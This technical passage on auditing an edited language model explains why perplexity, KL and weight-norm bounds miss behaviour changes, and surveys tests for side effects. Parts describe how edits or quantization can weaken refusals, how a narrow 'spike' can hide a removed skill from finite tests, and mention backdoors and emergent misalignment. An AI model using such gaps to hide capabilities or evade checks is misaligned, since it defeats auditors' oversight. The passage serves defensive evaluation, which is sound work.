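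On OLMoE-1B-7B, an editor may flip the signs of 27,550 selected output weights in any combination. The margin test was run on 8,192 fresh pieces of text under two settings for the model's working memory, and it failed on 4 pieces under the first setting and 6 under the second. The chance that any permitted combination changes a required prediction on new text is therefore at most 0.22% under the first setting and 0.26% under the second, at about 98% confidence.

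They also bounded the added log-loss below 0.0233 nats per token for every edit in the family. This corresponds to a perplexity ratio of at most 1.024, but they capped very large losses, so ordinary perplexity could rise further.

This is the most practical guarantee here, and a developer who wants to prune an output layer could use it. It uses algebra to cover all 2²⁷⁵⁵⁰ combinations of sign changes and sampling to cover the text.

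Our supplier can't, because it edited an MLP block in the middle of the model. Eamaz and Soltanalian explain that separate guarantees for each layer don't combine in ordinary models, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. The guarantees do combine in one case, when a model uses fixed rules to send each input to a single specialist component.

### Proving that a skill is gone

Even a tight bound on drift would show only how far the outputs move. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) criticize BlockCert for this in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, arguing that an unwanted skill can survive a large change in the outputs and that a small change can damage a skill users need. In Andric's tests, the copied blocks shifted TinyLlama's internal states by up to 2.13 with almost no effect on perplexity, which also suggests that distance is a poor measure of harm.

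Uddin and colleagues instead prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. For small networks, they do this exactly:

1. Choose an output of the network that is positive when the skill is active.
2. Write the edited network as equations, with every weight as an exact fraction. Each ReLU, a unit that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, becomes two cases.
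3. Ask a solver to find an input in the region for which the output is still positive. If the solver establishes that there is none, this proves the removal.
4. Repeat the search for the skill that should survive, this time looking for an input where it fails.

They then enlarge the region until the solver finds a counterexample. The certified radius is the distance the region can grow before this happens, and it measures how much disturbance the guarantee covers.

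The method gives strong results, but only at a tiny scale. The most complex transformer of this kind that it certified exactly reads six tokens and represents each as 8 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a model like the supplier's. The proof covers every possible six-token input, plus some numerical noise. The edit made the preserved skill more fragile, reducing its certified radius from 0.034 to 0.013. With 12 numbers per token instead of 8, the solver exceeded its five-minute limit once noise was added, even with one attention head.

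For a more standard transformer with two layers, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which tracks upper and lower limits on each value through the network. Anything this method proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true claims. It certified removal for input changes up to a distance of 0.0091, and a deliberate attack first succeeded at 0.03. Changing a single token moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance, so the guarantee covers small numerical changes to a prompt but not rewording.

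A stronger edit does not always remove a skill more thoroughly. In one small network, the edit lowers the activity of three neurons by a chosen amount. The skill is removed for amounts from 0.5 to 1.5, returns between 1.5 and 2.5, and is removed again from 2.5 upward. It returns because one of the neurons had been suppressing it, and the edit silences that neuron. So even if a weaker version of an edit passed, an auditor shouldn't assume that a stronger one is safe.

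The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that the solver proved but the running program violated by about 10⁻¹⁶, because computers round numbers. Their main proofs leave a small safety margin for this error. A language model that runs in 16 bits would need a far larger margin.

#### An edit that passed 40,401 tests

One experiment shows why proofs are useful: tests can miss a skill that remains after an edit. The edit seemed to remove one of two skills from a network with two inputs. Tests at all 40,401 points of a 201 × 201 grid and at 300 random points indicated that the skill was gone. A solver proved that the other skill had survived, but it also found an input where the supposedly removed skill still worked. That input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

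This network was designed to fool the tests, but ordinary training can produce the same problem. It appeared in 3 of 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs, and in none of 160 with two or three. In all three cases, the surviving skill occupied less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

The paper also proves a general theorem: no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal. "Deterministic" means that the same answers always lead to the same next question and the same verdict. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the network's outputs. The argument is short:

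1. Take an edited network from which the skill really has gone, and suppose that it passes the test.
2. The test used finitely many inputs, so it left gaps. Perhaps it tried 0.4 and 0.5 for the first input but nothing in between.
3. Add three neurons that produce a narrow spike inside the gap and exactly zero elsewhere. Make the spike high enough to switch the skill back on.
4. The new network gives the same answer to every question in the test, so it passes too, although the skill survives in the gap.

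The spike has a simple formula. If ρ is the ReLU function, c is the centre, w is half the width and β sets the height, it is

β [ ρ(x − c + w) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − c − w) ].

The output has slope β up to the centre and −β after it. Beyond the far edge, the slopes β, −2β and β cancel, so the output stays at zero. Choosing later queries based on earlier results doesn't help, because the two networks have returned the same results so far. A test of this kind must therefore either pass some failed removals or never pass a successful one.

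#### What the theorem excludes

The theorem doesn't apply to a tester who picks inputs at random after the developer has fixed the network. Judging by the grid points in the example, the band took up about 0.15% of the region. With 300 random inputs, the chance of finding it was about 36%, and with 2,000 it would have been 95%. For any number of random inputs, someone can construct a band narrow enough that the test will probably miss it, so random testing can limit the likely size of an undetected band but can't rule one out.

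It also excludes testers who analyse the weights, as the solver does. The auditor of an open-weight model has the weights, but comparing the edited file with the baseline might not reveal the problem, because the baseline can already contain the spike, hidden by the working skill. The edit then removes everything except the spike.

The theorem has two further limits for language models. First, it applies to inputs that vary continuously, but language models take discrete tokens, so a gap between two tested inputs may not correspond to any text. Prompts up to a given length are finite in number, but testing them all is still impractical, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Second, the theorem concerns complete removal, while perplexity is an average. A pocket covering a millionth of the inputs would barely affect that average, so the theorem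 gives no reason to doubt the statistical test of the drift bound.

The proofs depend on an exact definition of the skill. Uddin and colleagues used rules such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, or the sum of two numbers when counting wraps around as on a clock. No such rule defines advice that could harm a patient on simvastatin. The researchers acknowledge that most real harms lack an exact definition, and call their work a proof of concept.

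### Methods that limit the weights

Several editing methods come with theorems, most of which bound the size or sensitivity of the edited matrix. These bounds are useful for a developer who plans many edits, but they don't limit what the model says.

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a matrix's condition number, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector divided by the least. Repeated edits raise the condition number, and a high one means that small changes can have large effects. In LLaMA-2, the combined change from 10 ROME edits could stretch a vector about 7-fold. After 200 edits, the combined change could stretch a vector 58-fold with ROME and 935-fold with MEMIT. The paper's method, PRUNE, shrinks any stretch in the combined change that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix.

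The PRUNE theorem bounds how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same value as before. But the model doesn't move its keys to compensate for an edit, so the theorem doesn't bound how much its answers change. The evidence that PRUNE preserves abilities comes from experiments. After 200 ROME edits to definitions of concepts, the locality score was 5.3% without PRUNE and 46.7% with it, so even with PRUNE the model changed more than half of the answers it should have kept.

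Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found a feedback loop in repeated edits. Larger weights lead the editor to compute longer value vectors, and writing these into the matrix makes the weights larger still. They counter this by rescaling each new value vector to a typical length from the unedited model. Under assumptions fitted to experimental data, they show mathematically that the expected norm of the matrix then stays bounded.

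The remedy works well for its purpose, but the model still gets worse on neighbouring facts. After 20,877 edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer 98.0% of the time, but its score on neighbouring prompts had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4. Methods that had collapsed completely scored about 50.

The theorem in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast the norm can grow as the number of edits, t, increases:

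| How the method handles earlier edits | Worst-case growth of the norm |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | Proportional to t |
| Tries to protect them | Proportional to log t |
| Gives the same result as making all the edits together | Stays below a constant |

A correction applied afterwards, such as PRUNE, has the same growth rate as the method it corrects. The theorem also assumes that the keys, and the gaps between current and intended values, stay below a fixed size. Both can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse, as Liu, Liu and colleagues note, so the guarantee can fail when the developer most needs it.

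In one case from their own results, the norm and general abilities held up better than locality. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with the best of the three approaches, the norm of the last edited matrix rose from 191 to 214, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth.

*CrispEdit* (2026) comes closer to a drift bound because it limits an estimate of lost capability instead of the size of the weights. It estimates how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in different directions, and restricts the edit to directions where the loss stays almost flat. Moving the weights by s in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hs², so an edit can move them a long way where h is close to zero. But this approximation gets less accurate for larger edits, and the curvature depends on the text used to estimate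 it. *CrispEdit* describes the loss in these directions as "nearly invariant", which is a good reason to use the method, but the loss still has to be measured on separate text.

Limits on a matrix's norm or condition number can't guarantee behaviour, because flipping the sign of every weight leaves both quantities unchanged but reverses the sign of every output. A limit on the difference between the old and new matrices would rule this out, and the proofs for drift classes can establish such a limit. However, any limit loose enough to allow the supplier's correction would probably also allow an edit of similar size that produces a warning against amoxicillin for patients on simvastatin and leaves the dangerous advice about clarithromycin in place.

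## What a perplexity bound does not show

Limits on the weights can't guarantee how an edited model behaves, so the auditor has to rely mainly on tests that run it. Suppose the supplier's file has a measured perplexity ratio of 1.004, with an upper confidence limit well below the strict bound of 1.01. The model could still have stopped giving an important warning, because perplexity is an average, depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, and covers only the test text.

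### Rare changes disappear in the average

Suppose an edit raises the log-loss on one token in 10,000 by 20 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean log-loss rises by 20 / 10,000 = 0.002 nats, so perplexity rises by a factor of exp(0.002), or about 1.002. But the affected token is now about 485 million times less likely, so the model will almost never write it.

A much smaller change can reverse a warning. If the edit cuts the probability of "not" in "Do not take itraconazole with simvastatin" from 0.99 to 0.01, the log-loss at that token rises by ln 99, or 4.6 nats. A test with 400 windows of 512 tokens has 204,800 tokens, so this change raises the mean log-loss by only about 0.00002. If nothing else changed, a measured perplexity ratio of 1.01 could result from about 440 such reversals, and a ratio of 1.05 from about 2,170.

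Checking the worst windows can still miss a large rise in loss at a single token. A rise of 20 nats at one token adds only 0.04 to the mean of a 512-token window, and the example limit in InvarLock's catalogue is 0.20. To catch it, the auditor would have to look at the tokens whose loss rose most.

Damage can also be spread too thinly for any token to stand out. Suppose that at every position the edited model has a 0.1% chance of writing something that ruins the answer, and is otherwise identical to the baseline. Log-loss rises by 0.001 nats per token, which gives a perplexity ratio of 1.001. But if the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of being ruined. Software that always picks the most likely token would avoid this problem.

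### Different predictions can have the same perplexity

Suppose that after the words "Take this medicine with", half of the leaflets in the test continue with "food" and half with "water". The edit swaps the model's preference:

| | Baseline | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "food" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "water" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean log-loss | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Perplexity | 2.04 | 2.04 |
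| Most likely token | food | water |

The perplexity ratio is exactly 1, but a model that always writes its most likely token now gives a different instruction every time.

Changes at different positions can cancel too. If the probability of one correct token goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and that of another from 0.4 to 0.2, the first log-loss falls by 0.69, the second rises by 0.69, and the mean stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues make this argument about compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). When they plotted the log-probabilities of individual tokens, those from the compressed models looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added.

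Symmetric random noise in a model's logits raises its log-loss slightly on average, because the model's probabilities have to sum to 1. The conclusion that any amount of such noise leaves perplexity unchanged is therefore a little too strong. For small noise, though, the rise is proportional to the square of the noise's size, so many predictions can shift before perplexity changes much.

### What a limit on KL divergence would add

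The auditor can compare the two models' full predictions instead of only the probability of the next token in the text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the baseline gives token j the probability pⱼ and the edited model gives it qⱼ, the divergence at that position is

D = Σⱼ pⱼ ln( pⱼ / qⱼ ).

D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. In the example with food and water, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.081 nats, although perplexity did not change. The auditor averages D over all positions in the test text.

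If the test text were sampled from the baseline model, the expected rise in log-loss would equal the KL divergence between the baseline and edited models. On text written by people, however, the edited model's predictions can differ from the baseline's without the model being any worse at predicting the text.

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on D into a limit on changes in probability. Let V be the total variation distance, ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|. This is the most by which the edit can have changed the probability of any set of next tokens, such as all the words that might begin a refusal. The inequality is

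V ≤ √(D/2).

In the example, V is 0.2 and the inequality gives 0.201, so it is almost exact. It also holds for averages over a text, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. A limit on the mean KL divergence therefore guarantees the following:

| Mean KL divergence, at most | Mean change in the probability of any chosen outcome, at most |
|---|---|
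| 0.0002 nats | 1 percentage point |
| 0.005 nats | 5 percentage points |
| 0.02 nats | 10 percentage points |

The divergence D is never negative, so if its mean is 0.002, at most 1% of positions can have a divergence of 0.2 or more. A perplexity bound doesn't guarantee this, because improvements at some positions can offset damage at others.

Pinsker's inequality describes the worst case. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the typical case in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the mean total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. This share was much less closely related to KL divergence. Felicio's figures imply that at a mean KL divergence of 0.01, between about 1% and 6% of top predictions change, depending on the model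 and the text.

KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare files tested on different texts. When two copies came from different models and texts, and their rates of changed predictions differed by at least 10%, the copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more predictions in 11% of pairs. Total variation ranked about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. Computing total variation takes no extra runs, so the auditor should report both measures. Felicio's results cover quantization, pruning and random noise, but not fine-tuning or edits that correct facts.

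For a small edit, the auditor also needs to check the software that measures the change. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's official KL divergence routine was least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original. When the routine compared two ways of running the same model, its error exceeded 600% in two common number formats. Calculating the divergence from the models' logits kept the error below 0.05%.

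Even a correct KL divergence is an average over the test text. If one token in 10,000 falls from a probability of 0.9 to almost zero, a drop of 20 nats in log-probability, the mean KL divergence rises by only about 0.002 nats.

### Text outside the test set

The perplexity ratio is measured only on the test text, so it does not reflect how the edit affects other inputs. Suppose the supplier tests only on drug leaflets, but 5% of what customers type is hurried lists of brand names. If the edit triples the perplexity of those lists and changes nothing else, the measured ratio is 1.00. Over everything customers type, the ratio would be exp(0.05 × ln 3), or 1.056, which exceeds a bound of 1.05.

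Refusals are probably the most important behavior that a perplexity bound does not cover. Leaflets and encyclopedia articles contain almost no requests for help with a poisoning, let alone requests followed by a refusal, so an edit could remove the model's refusals and leave the perplexity ratio close to 1.

Perplexity is computed with teacher forcing, so it does not show how the edited model continues after its own mistakes. A perplexity test can also miss a hidden trigger, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists persistent backdoors among the known ways to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

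### Perplexity is good at detecting collapse

The perplexity test is still worth running, because an edit to a single fact can wreck a whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* and proposed detecting it with perplexity, which takes little compute to measure. They used ROME to make each edit in CounterFact on a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity on 50 sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse, and found that 77 edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 GPT-J and 21 Llama2-7b.

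The worst edit to Llama2-7b raised its perplexity from 37.25 to 7,751. Its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell from 78.5% to 50.9%, about what guessing would give.

The locality score can miss a collapse like this. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model got the maximum locality score, but its perplexity rose from about 68 to 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%. Another edit scored zero for locality but left both perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged.

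Yang and colleagues tested whether perplexity tracks ability more generally by making 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities up to about 50,000. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task. But they spread 20 of the 23 versions roughly evenly between the original perplexity and 1,000. For Llama2-7b, that spacing is about 50, so even the mildest damage would more than double the original perplexity. The correlation is therefore no evidence about how ability differs between perplexity ratios of 1.01 and 1.05. They recommend perplexity only for spotting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons of ability.

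Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, found the same rare collapses while studying whether a second edit can undo the first. ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL in 4 of 1,000 cases, with a largest ratio of 80,459. Editing the same four facts, whose subjects were "Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay", also collapsed GPT-J. Most of the edits that collapsed these two models in the 2024 study also had a single common word at the start of the prompt as their subject. The supplier's subject, "simvastatin", is a rarer word in the middle of a sentence, so a collapse is less likely, but the test takes so little effort that there is no reason to skip it.

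Their results for GPT-J also show how much damage perplexity can miss. The last column gives the share of prompts about neighbouring facts on which the edited model still preferred the right answer to the newly inserted one:

| Method | Median perplexity ratio | Largest ratio | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.0001 | 1,204 | 79.0% |
| MEMIT | 1.0003 | 1.002 | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 1.021 | 1.68 | 10.2% |

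A typical fine-tuned file would pass a bound of 1.05 even though the model prefers the inserted answer on about 90% of the neighbouring prompts. For our supplier, the equivalent would be a model that names clarithromycin as the drug to avoid with almost everything.

A bound of 1.01 would reject most of those files, but it would not detect ROME's smaller side effects. When Caddeo and colleagues used a second ROME edit to restore the original fact, the preserved share rose from 79.0% to 83.9%. The first edit therefore probably lowered that share by about five percentage points, while perplexity typically rose by 0.01%.

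### Losing the ability to weigh evidence

Perplexity can also indicate that an edit did harm when accuracy does not, or the reverse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested 174 facts that the unedited model could recall and that none of the edits had touched. For each fact, Anand showed the model a passage that agreed with its memory or contradicted it, and measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to its own. Some contradicting passages were genuine updates, and others were false.

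A pharmacy assistant that looks up leaflets constantly has to choose which sources to accept. It should accept a new warning from the manufacturer but not an outdated page or a forum post. If it can't decide, it should at least be less confident, so that the software can pass the question to a pharmacist.

Anand's main score measures whether a model's confidence is a useful guide to when it is right. The score is the average of the error rates as decisions are added in order from most to least confident. A rise in the score means that the model makes more mistakes or is more confident in the ones it makes.

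| Version of the model | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy | Rise in error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.80 | 62.75% | 0 |
| Random change matched in size to an edit | 9.90 | 62.50% | 0.005 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% | 0.102 |
| Severe random change | 25.97 | 37.25% | 0.088 |
| Cautiously tuned LoRA | 28.96 | 62.75% | 0.107 |

The LoRA edits did not change accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so an auditor who measured only that would have missed the harm. The harm also appeared outside the artificial test, in a separate experiment where the model answered questions after a search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Accuracy there fell from 59.2% before the edits to 47.1% after them.

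Perplexity nearly tripled, so any reasonable drift bound would have rejected the file, even though accuracy did not reveal a problem. However, perplexity doesn't identify what is wrong. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model had a similar perplexity of 30.70, but its MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, close to guessing.

Anand argues that the loss is specific to editing and not a symptom of general damage. The severe random change is the relevant control because its perplexity is close to the LoRA model's. It harmed the weighing of evidence less than LoRA did (0.088 against 0.107), while destroying much more general knowledge. That difference in harm is modest. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of this harm, because MEMIT caused almost as much as LoRA with a perplexity ratio of only 1.17.

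A ratio of 1.17 would still exceed InvarLock's looser limit of 1.10, so the experiment doesn't show that a file can pass a tight bound and lose this ability. The experiment comes from a preprint by a single researcher, and on a second model the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits. Our supplier has made only one edit, so its model is much less likely to have this problem.

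### Compressed models that pass and still behave differently

Better evidence about small perplexity changes comes from compression, where developers want no change in behaviour. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tasks. Up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of change largely cancelled, so accuracy changed by at most 2%. KL divergence correlated closely with the number of changed answers, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU.

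A count of changed answers can't show whether the model got better or worse. If compression changes the result on 100 of 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if 50 answers become correct and 50 become incorrect, but falls by 4 percentage points if 30 become correct and 70 become incorrect. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two pruned versions of a model had the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and had changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

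Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether these measures can at least rank compressed models by quality. They ran 28 versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, on a range of benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher perplexity ratio always went with a lower score:

| Versions compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
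| All | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| Close to the original | +0.09 | −0.25 |

Neither correlation in the second row is statistically significant. Using KL divergence, longer contexts, or text closer to the benchmarks did not give better results there. This fits the pattern in edited models, where perplexity separates badly damaged files from good ones but doesn't rank the good ones.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-off for "close to the original" at the point below which KL divergence no longer correlated significantly with quality, so their definition partly produces the result. The versions in this group also have similar scores, so they would be hard to rank by any measure. The researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, whose own compressed model was among those tested.

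#### Refusals

Benchmark scores don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Quality was measured by coherence and similarity to reference answers, not by perplexity. The milder formats, with about five or more bits per weight, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

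Other results are less consistent. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantized models returned to unsafe behaviour although their perplexity stayed low. However, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and calls the evidence on ordinary post-training quantization inconclusive. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression can reduce one kind of harm and make another worse, and recommends always reporting both perplexity and safety.

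The most direct evidence on small changes in likelihood comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026), which compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a log-loss 0.038 nats per token higher than the original's, measured on the original's replies to harmless prompts. This is a perplexity ratio of 1.039, which would pass a bound of 1.05. But the copy complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original.

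The copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It could refuse a pharmacist's legitimate question about overdoses.

Kaya then added only half of the rounding error to the original weights. Log-loss rose by 0.005 nats, a perplexity ratio of 1.005, which would pass even the strict bound of 1.01. Compliance with jailbreaks still fell by 5.8 points. Kaya built this version for the experiment and it matches no format that people use, but it shows that refusals can change while perplexity barely moves.

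A larger rise in log-loss didn't reliably mean a larger change in refusals. In one test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B whose log-loss rose by 0.144 nats complied with harmful requests more often, while another whose log-loss rose by 0.265 nats showed no significant change. Random weight changes as large as the rounding error had no consistent effect, so a limit on the size of the change wouldn't have predicted the result.

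None of the 8-bit copies changed these rates significantly. The study covers only models with 3 to 4 billion weights and mostly relies on another language model to judge the replies. Still, if our supplier publishes a 4-bit version for cheaper hardware, a perplexity ratio of 1.04 would be weak evidence that it refuses the same requests as the 16-bit file.

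## Testing behaviour outside the edit

Kaya's compressed models refused different requests even though their perplexity had barely changed, so the auditor has to test refusals and other behaviour outside the declared scope directly. Six kinds of test each cover part of it:

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction comparison | Unrelated prompts | How far the models' probabilities differ | Whether a change is harmful |
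| Changed answers | Fixed questions | A list of answers that differ | Anything not on the list |
| Ability benchmarks | Questions with known answers | Scores for knowledge, mathematics and so on | Narrow damage |
| Safety tests | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | Refusal rates | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Behavioural-shift test | A stream of prompts and a way to score the answers | An alarm if the scores have shifted too far | Rare changes and changes that cancel |
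| Side-effect search | Many varied prompts | Written descriptions of differences | Rare changes |

The auditor should run each test on the baseline too.

### Comparing predictions on unrelated prompts

The KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions can reveal damage before any answer changes. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with each of several methods and measured this divergence on the edited prompts, paraphrases of them, and unrelated prompts.

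A successful edit has to change the prediction of the new answer. For the first two contexts, they therefore also calculated a version that leaves out the intended token and rescales the probabilities of the others. For unrelated prompts, they separated positions inside the prompt from positions where the model predicts the answer. The table gives mean divergences in nats for edits from CounterFact:

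| Method | Edited prompts, other tokens | Paraphrases, other tokens | Unrelated prompts, inside the prompt | Unrelated prompts, at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 14.31 | 13.51 | 15.14 | 13.91 |
| UltraEdit | 4.65 | 3.46 | 3.22 | 4.52 |
| LocFT-BF | 8.97 | 8.12 | 2.48 | 10.14 |
| KLOD | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 1.13 |

UltraEdit calculates its changes directly, while LocFT-BF fine-tunes one matrix on all the edits together. KLOD, the researchers' own method, also fine-tunes one matrix, but it stops strengthening a new answer once its probability reaches 85% and penalises changes to other predictions. Because KLOD applies this penalty when training on the edited prompts, its results on unrelated prompts are the fairer test.

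Even KLOD's result there is poor in absolute terms. Under Pinsker's inequality, a mean divergence of 1.13 nats could shift the probability of a chosen outcome by up to 75 percentage points on average. KLOD preserved about 45% of the model's top predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 2% for LocFT-BF. A single edit should do far less damage than 3,000 edits.

Divergence depends on where in the text it is measured. KLOD's was eight times higher at the answer than inside the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit diverged less than KLOD inside unrelated prompts (0.19 against 0.26) but much more at the answer (2.99 against 1.54). Averaging over every token could therefore lead an auditor to prefer the wrong file. The auditor should report divergence at answer positions separately and read the prompts with the largest divergences.

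A supplier who strengthens an edit to fix its failures on paraphrases may cause new failures elsewhere, so the auditor must test the edit and its side effects on the same file. In the same experiments, when Jeong and colleagues raised KLOD's 85% threshold to almost 100%, success on paraphrases rose from 47% to 62%, but the share of unrelated predictions preserved fell from 45% to 19%.

### Counting changed answers

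To check whether the edit made any right answers wrong, which divergence doesn't show, the auditor gives the baseline and the edited model the same fixed list of questions and sorts the answers into those that stayed right, stayed wrong, became right or became wrong. If the software samples answers at random, the auditor should also run the baseline twice to see how many answers change without an edit.

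Searching the other answers only for the inserted one, here "clarithromycin", would save work and catch an edit that made the model warn against clarithromycin with everything, but it would miss most other damage. With KLOD on CounterFact, about 55% of predictions on unrelated prompts changed, and fewer than a quarter of the changed predictions switched to a token from the new answer. On ZsRE, fewer than 1% did.

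The auditor can save work more safely by concentrating on answers that changed. If the edited model gives the same answer as the baseline, the edit has caused no new error in that answer. Free-form answers often change only in wording, so another language model could pick out those whose meaning changed. A pharmacist would then read these, along with a random sample of the rest to check whether that model missed any.

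### General abilities

Two studies from 2024 showed that editing facts in a model can harm its unrelated abilities. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested them on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. Performance fluctuated but generally fell as edits accumulated. In the worst case, a single edit with KN, a method that changes individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to almost zero on every task.

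*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods preserved Llama2-7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits. After 10,000 edits, the tested models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. Larger models held up better when edited with ROME, and models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly than those that weren't.

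These results justify a benchmark run even for a small edit, mainly to catch a disaster. A good score is much weaker evidence that other behaviour stayed the same. Jeong and colleagues averaged scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, factual questions, sentiment and translation. These are some of their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits:

| Method and source of the edits | Average ability score | Unrelated predictions preserved |
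|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.1 | 100% |
| UltraEdit, CounterFact | 60.8 | 6% |
| LocFT-BF, ZsRE | 62.1 | 51% |
| KLOD, ZsRE | 61.4 | 86% |

LocFT-BF left the average ability score unchanged but altered about half of the predictions on unrelated prompts, while KLOD preserved far more of them. An auditor who relied on the benchmarks would still have preferred LocFT-BF.

The average can also rise as a model gets worse. After 1,000 edits with FT-M, another form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ability score fell from 54.8 to 15.3. After 3,000 edits it had risen to 32.4, although the model gave the new answer on fewer than 1% of the edited prompts. The auditor should report each benchmark separately and include tasks that customers use, such as summarizing a leaflet or answering in Spanish.

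### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Li, Liu and colleagues also concluded that editing weakens safety, but they didn't test whether models refuse dangerous requests. They used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and ToxiGen, where the model classifies statements as toxic or harmless. A model could do well on both and still explain how to poison someone. With many methods, these scores improved after 100 edits, but by then some methods had badly damaged general abilities, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

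*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) tests harmful requests directly and shows that small changes to the weights can strongly affect refusals. One edit made chat models answer nearly all jailbreak prompts, while another made them answer almost none.

The answer format a test asks for also matters. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, compared how often models gave harmful answers in ordinary text and in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. Editing widened the gap between the two rates, so a test that asks only for ordinary text could underestimate the damage. Putting examples in the prompt further raised the rate of harmful pseudocode. These effects were generally weaker in the larger of the two Llama-2 models.

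Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called "emergent misalignment". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions, so a test with only a handful of questions could easily miss it.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples appeared to fix the models almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained this. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore test a wide range of questions about values and harm. The findings are less relevant to our supplier, who changed one fact without further training.

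A basic refusal test needs harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Suppose the auditor gives the baseline and edited models the same 1,000 harmful requests. The edited model complies with 12 that the baseline refused, and refuses 8 that the baseline answered. Compliance has risen by 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.45, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is about 1.1 points. The auditor should also read the 12 new failures, since even one could be serious enough to stop the release.

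### A sequential test for shifts in behaviour

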